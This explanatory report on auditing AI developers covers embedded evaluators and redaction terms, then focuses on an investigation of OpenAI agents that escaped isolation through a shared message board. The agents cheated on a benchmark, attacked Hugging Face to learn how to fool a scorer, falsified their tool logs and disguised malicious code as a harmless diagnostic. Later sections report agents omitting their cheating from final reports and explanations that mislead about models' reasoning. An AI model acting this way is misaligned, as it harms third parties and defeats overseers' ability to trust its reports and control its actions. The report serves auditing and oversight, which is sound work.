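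New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, is similar but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and creates a supervisory office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

None of these European or US laws gives an independent auditor a right to see a model's raw reasoning, so an auditor who wants it needs the developer's agreement.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

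In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal activity).

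Anthropic's programme with METR and OpenAI's with Transluce differ a good deal. *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-level access* (Akinai, 2026), a news report in Japanese, sets out Anthropic's terms in detail. Transluce published its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests, with a handful of models, including their raw reasoning |
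| Limits on access | A few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | OpenAI decides whether to grant anything beyond the agreed scope |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it in preset categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
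| Payment | METR accepts no money from AI companies, but uses free computing credits from them | Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment |

Anthropic's examples of excluded material do not include raw reasoning, so METR's team can presumably read it. Excluding architecture is more awkward, because a model's design affects how much it can reason without writing anything down. According to Akinai, Anthropic excludes it because evaluators also work with its competitors, a leak would be damaging, and architecture seldom matters much to a risk assessment. Staff can share it with explicit internal approval when it is highly relevant. An auditor who wants to rely on a chain of thought that shows nothing wrong has good reason to ask for that approval.

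METR's terms with Anthropic are the most generous of three levels. An evaluator at the lowest level sees only what Anthropic chooses for a narrow investigation and needs the company's permission to publish. At the next level, evaluators see more, can publish without permission, and can state publicly whether they think a redaction was justified. METR has the same publication rights and much deeper access. Anthropic's other evaluators are all at an early stage, with narrower access and weaker rights.

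OpenAI's assessors have narrower mandates. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees about the limits on their access. METR, which will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, has more freedom than Transluce in one respect because it can set its own priorities within that run.

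Apollo Research's assignment is the most relevant to disclosure. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

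Apollo also agreed not to publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz quotes this rule, which is unusual. Suppose an engineer mentions that the delivery agent's training rewarded only passing tests. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo could not find it in the training records, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how that limited its conclusions.

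OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter more, because these models may have no system card either. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management, though not the public, will see them.

### Redaction in practice

Much can depend on what companies redact, as METR's work this year shows. METR said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the report.

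METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) carries a very different notice. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up its competitors. METR also writes that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, which is broader than the preset categories in the October announcement.

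METR could disclose all this and list important evidence that it could and could not discuss. This is valuable because readers know they are relying on METR's judgement, though they still can't check it. The Court of Justice's approach to trade secrets would be better here, because a third party with no stake in the outcome would see the disputed passages and decide what to release. Anthropic makes that decision itself. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a dispute to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which is more independent than the managers it oversees but is still part of OpenAI's governance.

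### Whether an invited auditor is independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to the companies they assess, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed the social ties and its use of a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges adds that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw.

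Anthropic's reply uses a narrower definition of independence. According to Akinai, it counts evaluators as independent if they hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR has a good claim to financial independence. It is funded by donations, refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies, and earns a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. Its operational independence is less clear, since its team uses Anthropic's offices, hardware and systems, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

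Anthropic also compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison holds for access, since both see what outsiders cannot, but not for authority, since a bank cannot dismiss examiners when it dislikes their findings. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

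Still, dependence has not made METR obviously timid. In October 2026, it published a review of Anthropic's own risk report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and it doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably detect a higher risk. According to Akinai, Anthropic redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. This is good evidence that an invited evaluator can publish criticism, but weaker evidence about what would happen if a finding threatened a product launch. Outsiders also cannot tell how many questions evaluators avoid in order to be invited back.

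An evaluator who refuses all cooperation with the developer may be fully independent but miss problems that arise during training or internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for such problems. It cites an incident that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and began much earlier in development.

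The objection is stronger when the developer pays the evaluator. Accenture, a consulting firm, will also place evaluators inside Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will fund the work directly and Accenture is already the largest user of its coding product. This arrangement is a poor model of independence by Anthropic's own definition. Anthropic acknowledges that the money should come from a pooled fund or governments, but argues that neither source exists yet.

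Outside funding would solve only part of the problem, because evaluators would still need the company's permission to enter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. To answer Gyges, such a scheme would have to let evaluators stay even when the company wants them to leave.

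## Checking that the record is complete and genuine

An auditor who receives a record from a developer has to establish that it is complete and that neither the developer nor the AI system has altered it. The most detailed public example is from August 2026, when two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigated how OpenAI's agents came to hack the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the material they received, how they tested it and what they could not settle.

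### The incident and the terms of the investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

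OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in an internal software store. They used it as a message board to share ways of cheating, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The first public account, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), appeared on 16 July and attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

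OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the benchmark contributed. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. The period formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agents' breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July was therefore out of scope.

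The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the raw reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the removals they disclose.

The most serious restriction was that the investigators could not query the main model, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. They could read what the model had written but could not run it again to see, for example, whether it would have behaved differently on a task it could solve.

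### What the reasoning revealed about motive

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most of the entries were fragments of files. After reassembly, there were about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had little need of stolen answers, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. Judging by their actions alone, though, they attacked to steal answers, since they looked for credentials, got into Hugging Face's systems and downloaded private data related to the benchmark.

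The agents' reasoning shows why they carried on. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated to get its flag. Many hoped to find out at Hugging Face how this scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and the agents could have passed by simply submitting the flags.

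Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model found that 97 showed some interest in the scorer. It judged this to be the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or other agents' work to be the main motive for roughly 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, and the two motives often overlapped, so the split is approximate. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions in its own account.

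The difference matters to an auditor looking for deception. Stealing an answer may only be a way to pass, but an agent that studies the examiner is trying to create a false impression of how it passed. The agents' immediate target was a program, but people at OpenAI would have relied on the resulting scores.

The reasoning is also good evidence of what the agents knew. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did so. Reasoning about how to avoid detection by people was rare and weak. One of the clearest attempts to mislead people was in an agent's actions, when it submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a description that made the code look like a harmless diagnostic.

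### Testing for missing transcripts

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators could not tell from these how many other relevant transcripts existed. But they also had the message board, a separate record of the same events. An agent had written each message, so a complete set of transcripts should include the action that posted it.

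On the second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for their authors. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI later searched more closely and traced six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack, traced a quarter of them, and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

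For the third visit, OpenAI therefore supplied 1,196 transcripts, covering every ExploitGym run by the two models between 7 and 13 July whose transcript contained the message board's address. This selection was better than the original because the investigators could understand the rule behind it and judge what it might miss. It also changed their findings, since only then did they learn that agents had successfully falsified some of their own records.

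When the tracing test was repeated on a new random sample of 100 messages, 93 were traced to the exact action that posted them and six more to an agent in the set, but no author was found for the last one. Most of the gaps arose because a transcript broke off early or an agent's computing environment had restarted and wiped its recent history.

An auditor can work out how much a sample like this proves. If a share p of all messages has no matching transcript, the chance that a random sample of n messages includes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For a sample of 100 with nothing missing:

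(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If a random sample of 100 items has none missing, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 3 per cent of the record is missing. This upper bound is roughly 3/n for a sample of n items, so a sample of 300 with none missing would lower it to about 1 per cent. If some sampled items are missing, the auditor instead finds the missing share of the record at which a sample would show that many gaps or fewer only 5 per cent of the time.

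| Result in a sample of 100 | Best estimate of missing share | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing | 0% | 3.0% |
| 1 message with no author found | 1% | 4.7% |
| 7 messages with no exact action found | 7% | 12.7% |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the message board, and that the transcripts contain just over 90 per cent of that activity. The sample supports both figures as best estimates, but the lower bounds at 95 per cent confidence are about 95 per cent for the agents' share and 87 per cent for the share in the transcripts. A separate estimate that restarts had wiped 3 to 4 per cent of these agents' activity is consistent with the best estimate for the transcripts.

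The test is much better at detecting large random gaps than a few deliberate ones. Suppose a developer removed the five most damaging transcripts, each from a different agent. If those five agents posted as often as the average agent, they wrote about 0.4 per cent of the messages, and a sample of 100 messages would include at least one of theirs only about a third of the time. An agent that read the board but never posted would not appear in the sample.

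The message board was not a complete record either, because agents also communicated through other parts of the software store and through outside services. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages within the store, which the investigators found plausible but did not check closely. OpenAI also supplied the copy of the board, so both records came through the same company, although they originated independently.

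An auditor of the delivery agent could run the same test using the shop's code history. Each change the agent made should match an action in some transcript. The shop keeps that history, so the developer could not easily remove a change from it to hide a missing transcript.

### Falsified records

Agents had falsified records of their tool use in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and they saw no agent use falsified records to achieve a larger goal. But the finding undermines the usual assumption that a log of actions is more reliable than a model's account of itself.

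The reasoning and commands in a transcript come from the model, and the developer's software can record them as the model produces them. The results come from the machine the agent is working on. If the agent gains control of that machine, the log still shows the agent's commands, but the reported results may differ from what the machine did. An auditor who sees three passing tests in the delivery agent's log should therefore run the tests again on a clean machine.

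In this case, the reasoning helped to expose the false records because agents discussed their tampering openly. A search for agents planning to manipulate their own chains of thought found none. The investigators' AI classifier found 96 transcripts with falsified records but missed at least one known case, so the true number is probably higher. The auditor can't count on agents to disclose their tampering, and an agent that tampered without mentioning it would have been harder to find.

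OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered results in the transcripts it gave the investigators. Both accounts could be accurate if the graders and monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI meant only changes to existing entries, which the investigators did not find either. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not ask OpenAI to clarify. When a developer says its logs are intact, an auditor needs to know which logs it means.

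Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that they had missed subtler falsification, or that an agent had edited its transcript afterwards. They argue that this is unlikely because they found only crude attempts, and agents capable of erasing all trace of their tampering would probably have left some attempts of intermediate sophistication too. This argument is reasonable for the week they studied but weaker for the days that followed, when agents gained much deeper access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it, so the agents might have deleted or changed messages before then.

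OpenAI also attested that it had not redacted the transcripts. The investigators saw no sign of redaction, but they had no technical means of confirming OpenAI's statement.

The investigators also had to estimate when events happened, because the transcripts gave no times for individual actions. They worked from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times and predicted each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes of the true time. But the worst was about nine hours off, and the test was easier than the real problem because known times tend to cluster. An auditor can use the estimates to follow the general course of the attack, but should be careful about claims that one agent acted before another where known times are sparse.

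### When the reader is also a suspect

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per transcript, or more than 30 working years for the whole set. The investigators therefore delegated most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model used by about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. OpenAI provided free use of the model, which the investigators valued at roughly $400,000.

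Some of its failures were ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It was often hard to follow, and the investigators expect it contains errors they did not catch.

Bias is a more worrying problem. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. When Sol described the malicious code submitted to Hugging Face, it did not make clear that the agent's harmless-sounding description of the code was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission. The investigators saw no clear case of Sol lying to them, but they are not confident they would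 have noticed.

This affects some findings more than others. When an AI reader reports that a message matches an action, a person can check the passage. The tracing test and the quotations about motive are therefore fairly safe. A report that hardly any agents tried to deceive people is much harder to confirm, because a person would have to read the transcripts in which the AI reader found nothing. A sympathetic reader is also most likely to make mistakes on this kind of question.

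An auditor can reduce the risk by giving the same transcripts to a model from another developer. The audited company may not want a competitor to receive its models' reasoning, but the auditor could run an open-weight model on the company's premises. The auditor should also read a random sample of the transcripts that the AI reader cleared, and plant some known examples of deception to see how many the AI reader catches. These trials also give the error rates needed to interpret a clean result.

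### Making tampering visible

The simplest protection is to keep the log where the system cannot reach it. This partly worked in the Hugging Face incident. Some agents edited or deleted logs on the machines they were using, but this did not affect the transcripts that investigators later read, because a separate mechanism had recorded them. A developer can strengthen this protection by immediately sending each entry to storage that accepts new entries but no changes, under credentials that neither the agent nor its machine holds.

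Separate storage does not stop the developer from altering the record, because the developer controls that storage. To guard against this, the developer can make a cryptographic commitment, a short value that fixes the contents of a record without revealing them. This is usually done with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of fixed length. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding two files with the same fingerprint is infeasible. The developer adds a random number to the file first, so that nobody can discover its contents by guessing them and comparing fingerprints.

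For a log that grows over time, each fingerprint can include the previous one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, eᵢ is the latest entry, and ‖ joins the values on either side of it. Altering or deleting an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If the developer sends the latest fingerprint to the auditor every hour, the auditor can detect any rewriting of earlier entries by recalculating the chain.

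The developer can also combine the fingerprints of many transcripts in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one value covers the whole set. This structure, called a Merkle tree, suits an audit in which most of the material must stay confidential. The auditor holds the single value, chooses transcripts at random and asks for only those. To check that one transcript belongs to a set of 1,300, the auditor needs only that transcript and about 11 other fingerprints.

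If OpenAI had deposited hourly commitments to its transcripts with an outsider from 7 July, the investigators could have ruled out later edits by agents or staff. The commitments would not have exposed the falsified tool records, which were already false when they entered the log, or revealed a run that OpenAI never logged. An auditor still needs a separate record to find missing runs, such as the message board or the bills for computing time. OpenAI's plan of action after the incident covers isolation, monitoring, alignment and incident response, but does not mention such commitments.

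The agents had a related problem when one accidentally impersonated another on the message board. They then began to attach digital signatures to their messages. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had posted public keys and signed 429 messages. But they had posted the keys on the same unprotected board, so a signature showed only that a message came from whoever had posted the key. At least one agent also appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. For the same reasons, an auditor should obtain a developer's public key through a separate channel and check the signatures.

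### Proving which model wrote the text

A commitment shows that a text has not changed since the developer committed to it, but the developer could have replaced the model's reasoning with a tidier version before then. An auditor who can run the model can look for this with fairly little compute by feeding the text back through the model and checking how probable each token was. Text that the model wrote should be about as probable as its other output, while a sentence that someone else inserted may contain a run of unlikely tokens. A careful edit could still pass this check. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not try the check on the main model because they had no access to it.

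If the developer wants to keep the weights secret, the auditor can check a zero-knowledge proof instead of running the model. Such a proof shows mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The developer first publishes a commitment C to the model's weights W. For a given input x and text y, it then proves that it knows weights W that match C and produce y from x with the recorded random choices. The auditor can verify the proof without seeing W, and a false claim has a negligible chance of passing.

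In outline, the developer translates the model's calculation into a very large set of equations, and the proof lets the auditor check that they all hold without seeing the values inside them. If a separate tool produces an explanation after the fact, the developer can also prove that the tool applied the stated procedure to the committed model. Producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model, so an auditor would probably ask for proofs of a few randomly chosen passages rather than of transcripts millions of tokens long. The auditor also has to confirm that the committed model is the one customers use, for instance by asking for proofs of answers that customers received.

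None of these methods tests whether an explanation is faithful. Suppose the delivery agent copies the three expected charges into its code but writes in its chain of thought that it has corrected a rounding error. That explanation would be false even if the auditor could trace every code change to a transcript, confirm from the fingerprints that nobody had edited the text, and verify a proof that the agent's model had written it.

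## Judging explanations and confessions given after a decision

An explanation is most likely to be false when it comes after the decision. Researchers built the best-known explanation tools for systems that turn a table of facts about a person into a decision, such as a credit score, and the tools' weaknesses are easiest to see in those systems.

### Explaining one refused loan

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula and approves anyone who reaches 80 points:

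score = 2 × income + 5 × years in job − 8 × missed payments

Income is annual, in thousands of euros. One applicant earns €30,000, has spent two years in her job and has missed one payment. Her score is 60 + 10 − 8 = 62, so the lender refuses her.

Feature attribution divides responsibility for a decision among the inputs, or features. Two common methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP compares the applicant with a reference group. It replaces the group's values with hers one feature at a time and averages each feature's effect on the score over every possible order. In a formula that only adds terms, the order makes no difference, and each feature's share is w(x − x̄), where w is its weight, x is her value and x̄ is the group's average. LIME makes many small changes to the applicant's details and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. In its simplest form, LIME would recover the lender's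 weights, which show how much the score changes when a feature changes by one unit.

| Feature | Applicant | Average applicant | Share of the gap (SHAP) | Effect of one unit (LIME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (€1,000s) | 30 | 40 | −20 | +2 |
| Years in job | 2 | 8 | −30 | +5 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | −4 | −8 |

The average applicant scores 116, and the SHAP shares add up to the 54 points between that score and hers. SHAP ranks her short time in the job first and the missed payment last, while LIME ranks the missed payment first. Both calculations are correct. The lender could also put income at the top of the LIME ranking by measuring it in tens of thousands of euros, since one unit would then be worth 20 points.

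A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. This applicant would have got the loan with €9,000 more income, with four more years in her job, or with two more years in her job and no missed payment. Removing the missed payment alone would not have been enough, even though LIME ranks it first. The EU Court of Justice suggested this kind of information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, but a lender could still choose which changes to mention.

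### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this freedom makes such explanations unsuitable when the parties have opposing interests. A company developing a skin cancer detection tool and the doctors who use it both want to find its errors, but a lender facing a discrimination complaint would prefer an explanation that nobody can contest.

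Their argument starts from the claim that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision. Every explanation method makes assumptions about what to highlight, so an outsider can rule out absurd methods but can't show that one reasonable method is more correct than another. The provider can therefore choose the method, its settings, the reference group and, to some extent, the model. If the lender compared the applicant only with younger people, who average €36,000, three years in the job and no missed payments, her SHAP shares would be −12 for income, −5 for years in the job and −8 for the missed payment. Income would become the main reason without the lender saying anything false.

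Real data leave even more room to choose among explanations. Bordt and colleagues used four methods to explain one model's prediction about one person. SHAP gave heavy weight to the first of 12 features, while another method gave the most weight to the ninth. On a German credit data set, a common type of model had more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. Their most worrying example shows that an explanation can look sensible even when the model has learned nothing useful. On breast cancer data, SHAP explanations of a model with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to tell from those of the same model trained on random labels.

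Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor who can query the system to check whether the explanations fit its decisions might as well ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for questions such as whether a lender treats men and women differently, but it goes a little too far as a general rule. An explanation can suggest what to test, and a written one commits the company to a claim that an auditor can refute. The auditor can also reduce the company's freedom by fixing the method and reference group before seeing any results.

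### The bouncer problem

A customer who sees only their own case is less able to judge an explanation. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a remote service to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but blames their shoes. The rejected person can confirm that their shoes are white, but not that the club bans white shoes.

A single explanation can never expose this lie, because the service can always find a rule that uses only permitted features and gives the same answer for that one person, and explain that rule instead of its own. Half of all permitted yes-or-no rules would work, because each rule has an opposite that reverses all its answers, and exactly one of the two agrees with the decision.

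Comparing several cases can expose a false explanation. If a bouncer says he turned someone away for wearing white shoes but lets in someone else wearing them, the shoes can't have been the whole reason. Le Merrer and Trédan define an incoherent pair as two cases that match on every permitted feature but receive opposite decisions. They prove that such a pair exists if and only if the system's decisions depend on a forbidden feature, but finding one is difficult.

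To measure this, they trained 30 small neural networks on the German credit data and treated four features as forbidden: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner. They then replaced applicants' forbidden details with those of other real applicants. Changing one feature reversed between 0.27 per cent of decisions (sex and marital status) and 2.27 per cent (being a foreigner). Changing all four reversed 4.25 per cent.

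The sampling formula for missing transcripts applies here too. If each pair has a chance p of being incoherent, an auditor who wants a 99 per cent chance of finding one needs

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

or about 107 pairs when changing all four features and about 1,700 when changing only sex and marital status. Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 and 2,555, but those numbers correspond to 99.9 per cent. Either way, it is a lot of applications for one customer, and a service can block people who send too many. For an auditor with black-box access it is a small automated job. A system that discriminates more rarely would need a longer search, and an unsuccessful search never proves that no pair exists.

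Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, one incoherent pair proves much less than it would for a model with fixed answers, and the auditor has to compare rates over many runs. A zero-knowledge proof could at least confirm that the explanation is about the model that made the decision.

### Models simple enough to read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes avoiding the problem by using models that people can read. The lender's formula is one, since anyone who has it can recalculate every decision and see that nationality is not an input. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, and objects that most people who use one have not tried to build a readable alternative.

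This option is available today for decisions based on a modest table of facts, including much of credit scoring, and an auditor can reasonably ask a lender why it did not use it. It is not available for a coding agent or a chatbot, because nobody has built a readable model with those abilities. But what these systems produce may be readable. The delivery agent is a black box, but an auditor can spot the three order numbers because the pricing function it repaired is ordinary code. A lender could similarly ask a language model to draft a scoring formula, check the formula, and use only that formula to make decisions.

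Owners of readable models can still mislead in some ways. For example, a lender can remove nationality from its model but keep postcode, which may carry much of the same information. Bordt and colleagues expected readable models to resist manipulation better, but knew of no research that had tested this with an owner who had something to hide.

### When models explain themselves

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. The main reason to doubt the answer comes from research on people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty per cent picked the pair on the far right and only 12 per cent the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone sincerely but wrongly denied that it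 had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour using common beliefs about what would cause it, so an observer who shared those beliefs would give much the same explanation.

Language models have learned from a vast number of human explanations, so they could easily give plausible explanations that don't match how they reached a decision. *Mind the Gap* found that models' explanations of their own classifications largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully follow the models' decision process. When the models described a change that would reverse their answer, making the change did not always reverse it. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) found no correlation between how plausible an explanation was and how well it helped people predict the model's other answers.

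Researchers at Anthropic point out that the true causes of a model's behaviour are usually unknown. A practical way to test an explanation is therefore to see whether it helps a reader predict what the model will do in a slightly different case. Anyone with black-box access can then run that case and check the prediction.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied this test to 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models answered yes-or-no questions from seven data sets, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Five predictor models then guessed each model's answer to a related question that differed in at most two details. They guessed once without the explanation and once with it, on 7,000 pairs of questions. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation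 delivers:

gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

Here A is the predictors' accuracy. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, it removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11 to 37 per cent. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar test with human participants as well as AI judges, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

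Most of the explanations' benefit did not require self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, out of total gains of 30 to 36 per cent. An outside observer could supply about nine-tenths of the benefit, much as Nisbett and Wilson would have expected. The remaining tenth is some evidence that models have information about themselves that observers lack.

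Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was 6 to 9 per cent for the leading models. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men.

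The models in these tests had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, and Mayne and colleagues say it is unknown whether the results hold for models that do. The results are also averages, and the gains ranged from 6 per cent on moral dilemmas to 43 per cent on diabetes. So an auditor should test the particular explanation. For instance, a few trial orders would refute a claim by the delivery agent that it had corrected a rounding error.

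### Asking what happened

An agent's ordinary report at the end of a task is a poor substitute for asking it directly what it did. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, followed the design of *ImpossibleBench* and gave models coding tasks with a test that contradicted the instructions. Five models cheated, in a total of 467 runs. Two AI judges agreed that the model's reasoning recognised the conflict in 97 per cent of these runs and considered whether a reviewer might notice in 35 per cent. The final report clearly explained the conflict in only 30 per cent, so most of the omissions did not come from failing to notice it. The figure for clear explanations was 84 per cent for Kimi K3 and zero for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Some reports said, accurately, that all the tests passed.

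In *Truthgate*, after 55 runs in which Claude models had cheated on similar tasks, Ghosh (2026) asked for a final report on what the model had changed, why, and anything the user should know. All 55 reports disclosed the cheating. Before the request, two of the models had not disclosed it in any of their 52 runs, mostly because they had written no message to the user. The models differ from those that cheated in Ozer and Nti's study, so other models may disclose less. But asking takes almost no effort, and an auditor should do it while the agent still has access to its whole conversation.

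### Training models to confess

In December 2025, OpenAI went further and described training a model to write a confession after its answer. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and mentions any doubts. A second AI model, the judge, rewards the confession for honesty alone, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer. With this training, the delivery agent would keep its reward for passing the three tests and earn another for admitting how it passed them.

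The hope is that honesty will be the easier way to earn that second reward. If a false confession would fool the judge half the time, an honest one earns more on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. The judge should readily accept it when the model can point to the lines of code it used to cheat.

Barak and colleagues tested this with a deliberately weak judge and a task that required sentences of fixed lengths. The model learned to fool the judge about its answers, for example by labelling sentences with the wrong word counts, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. The same judge also rewarded the model's confessions, but these became nearly 100 per cent accurate.

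On other tests of known misbehaviour, the trained model admitted it considerably more often than the untrained one, although the rate varied widely between tests. Much of the improvement came from cases where the untrained model had said it was unsure. Training may therefore have made the model more thorough, whether or not it also became more honest.

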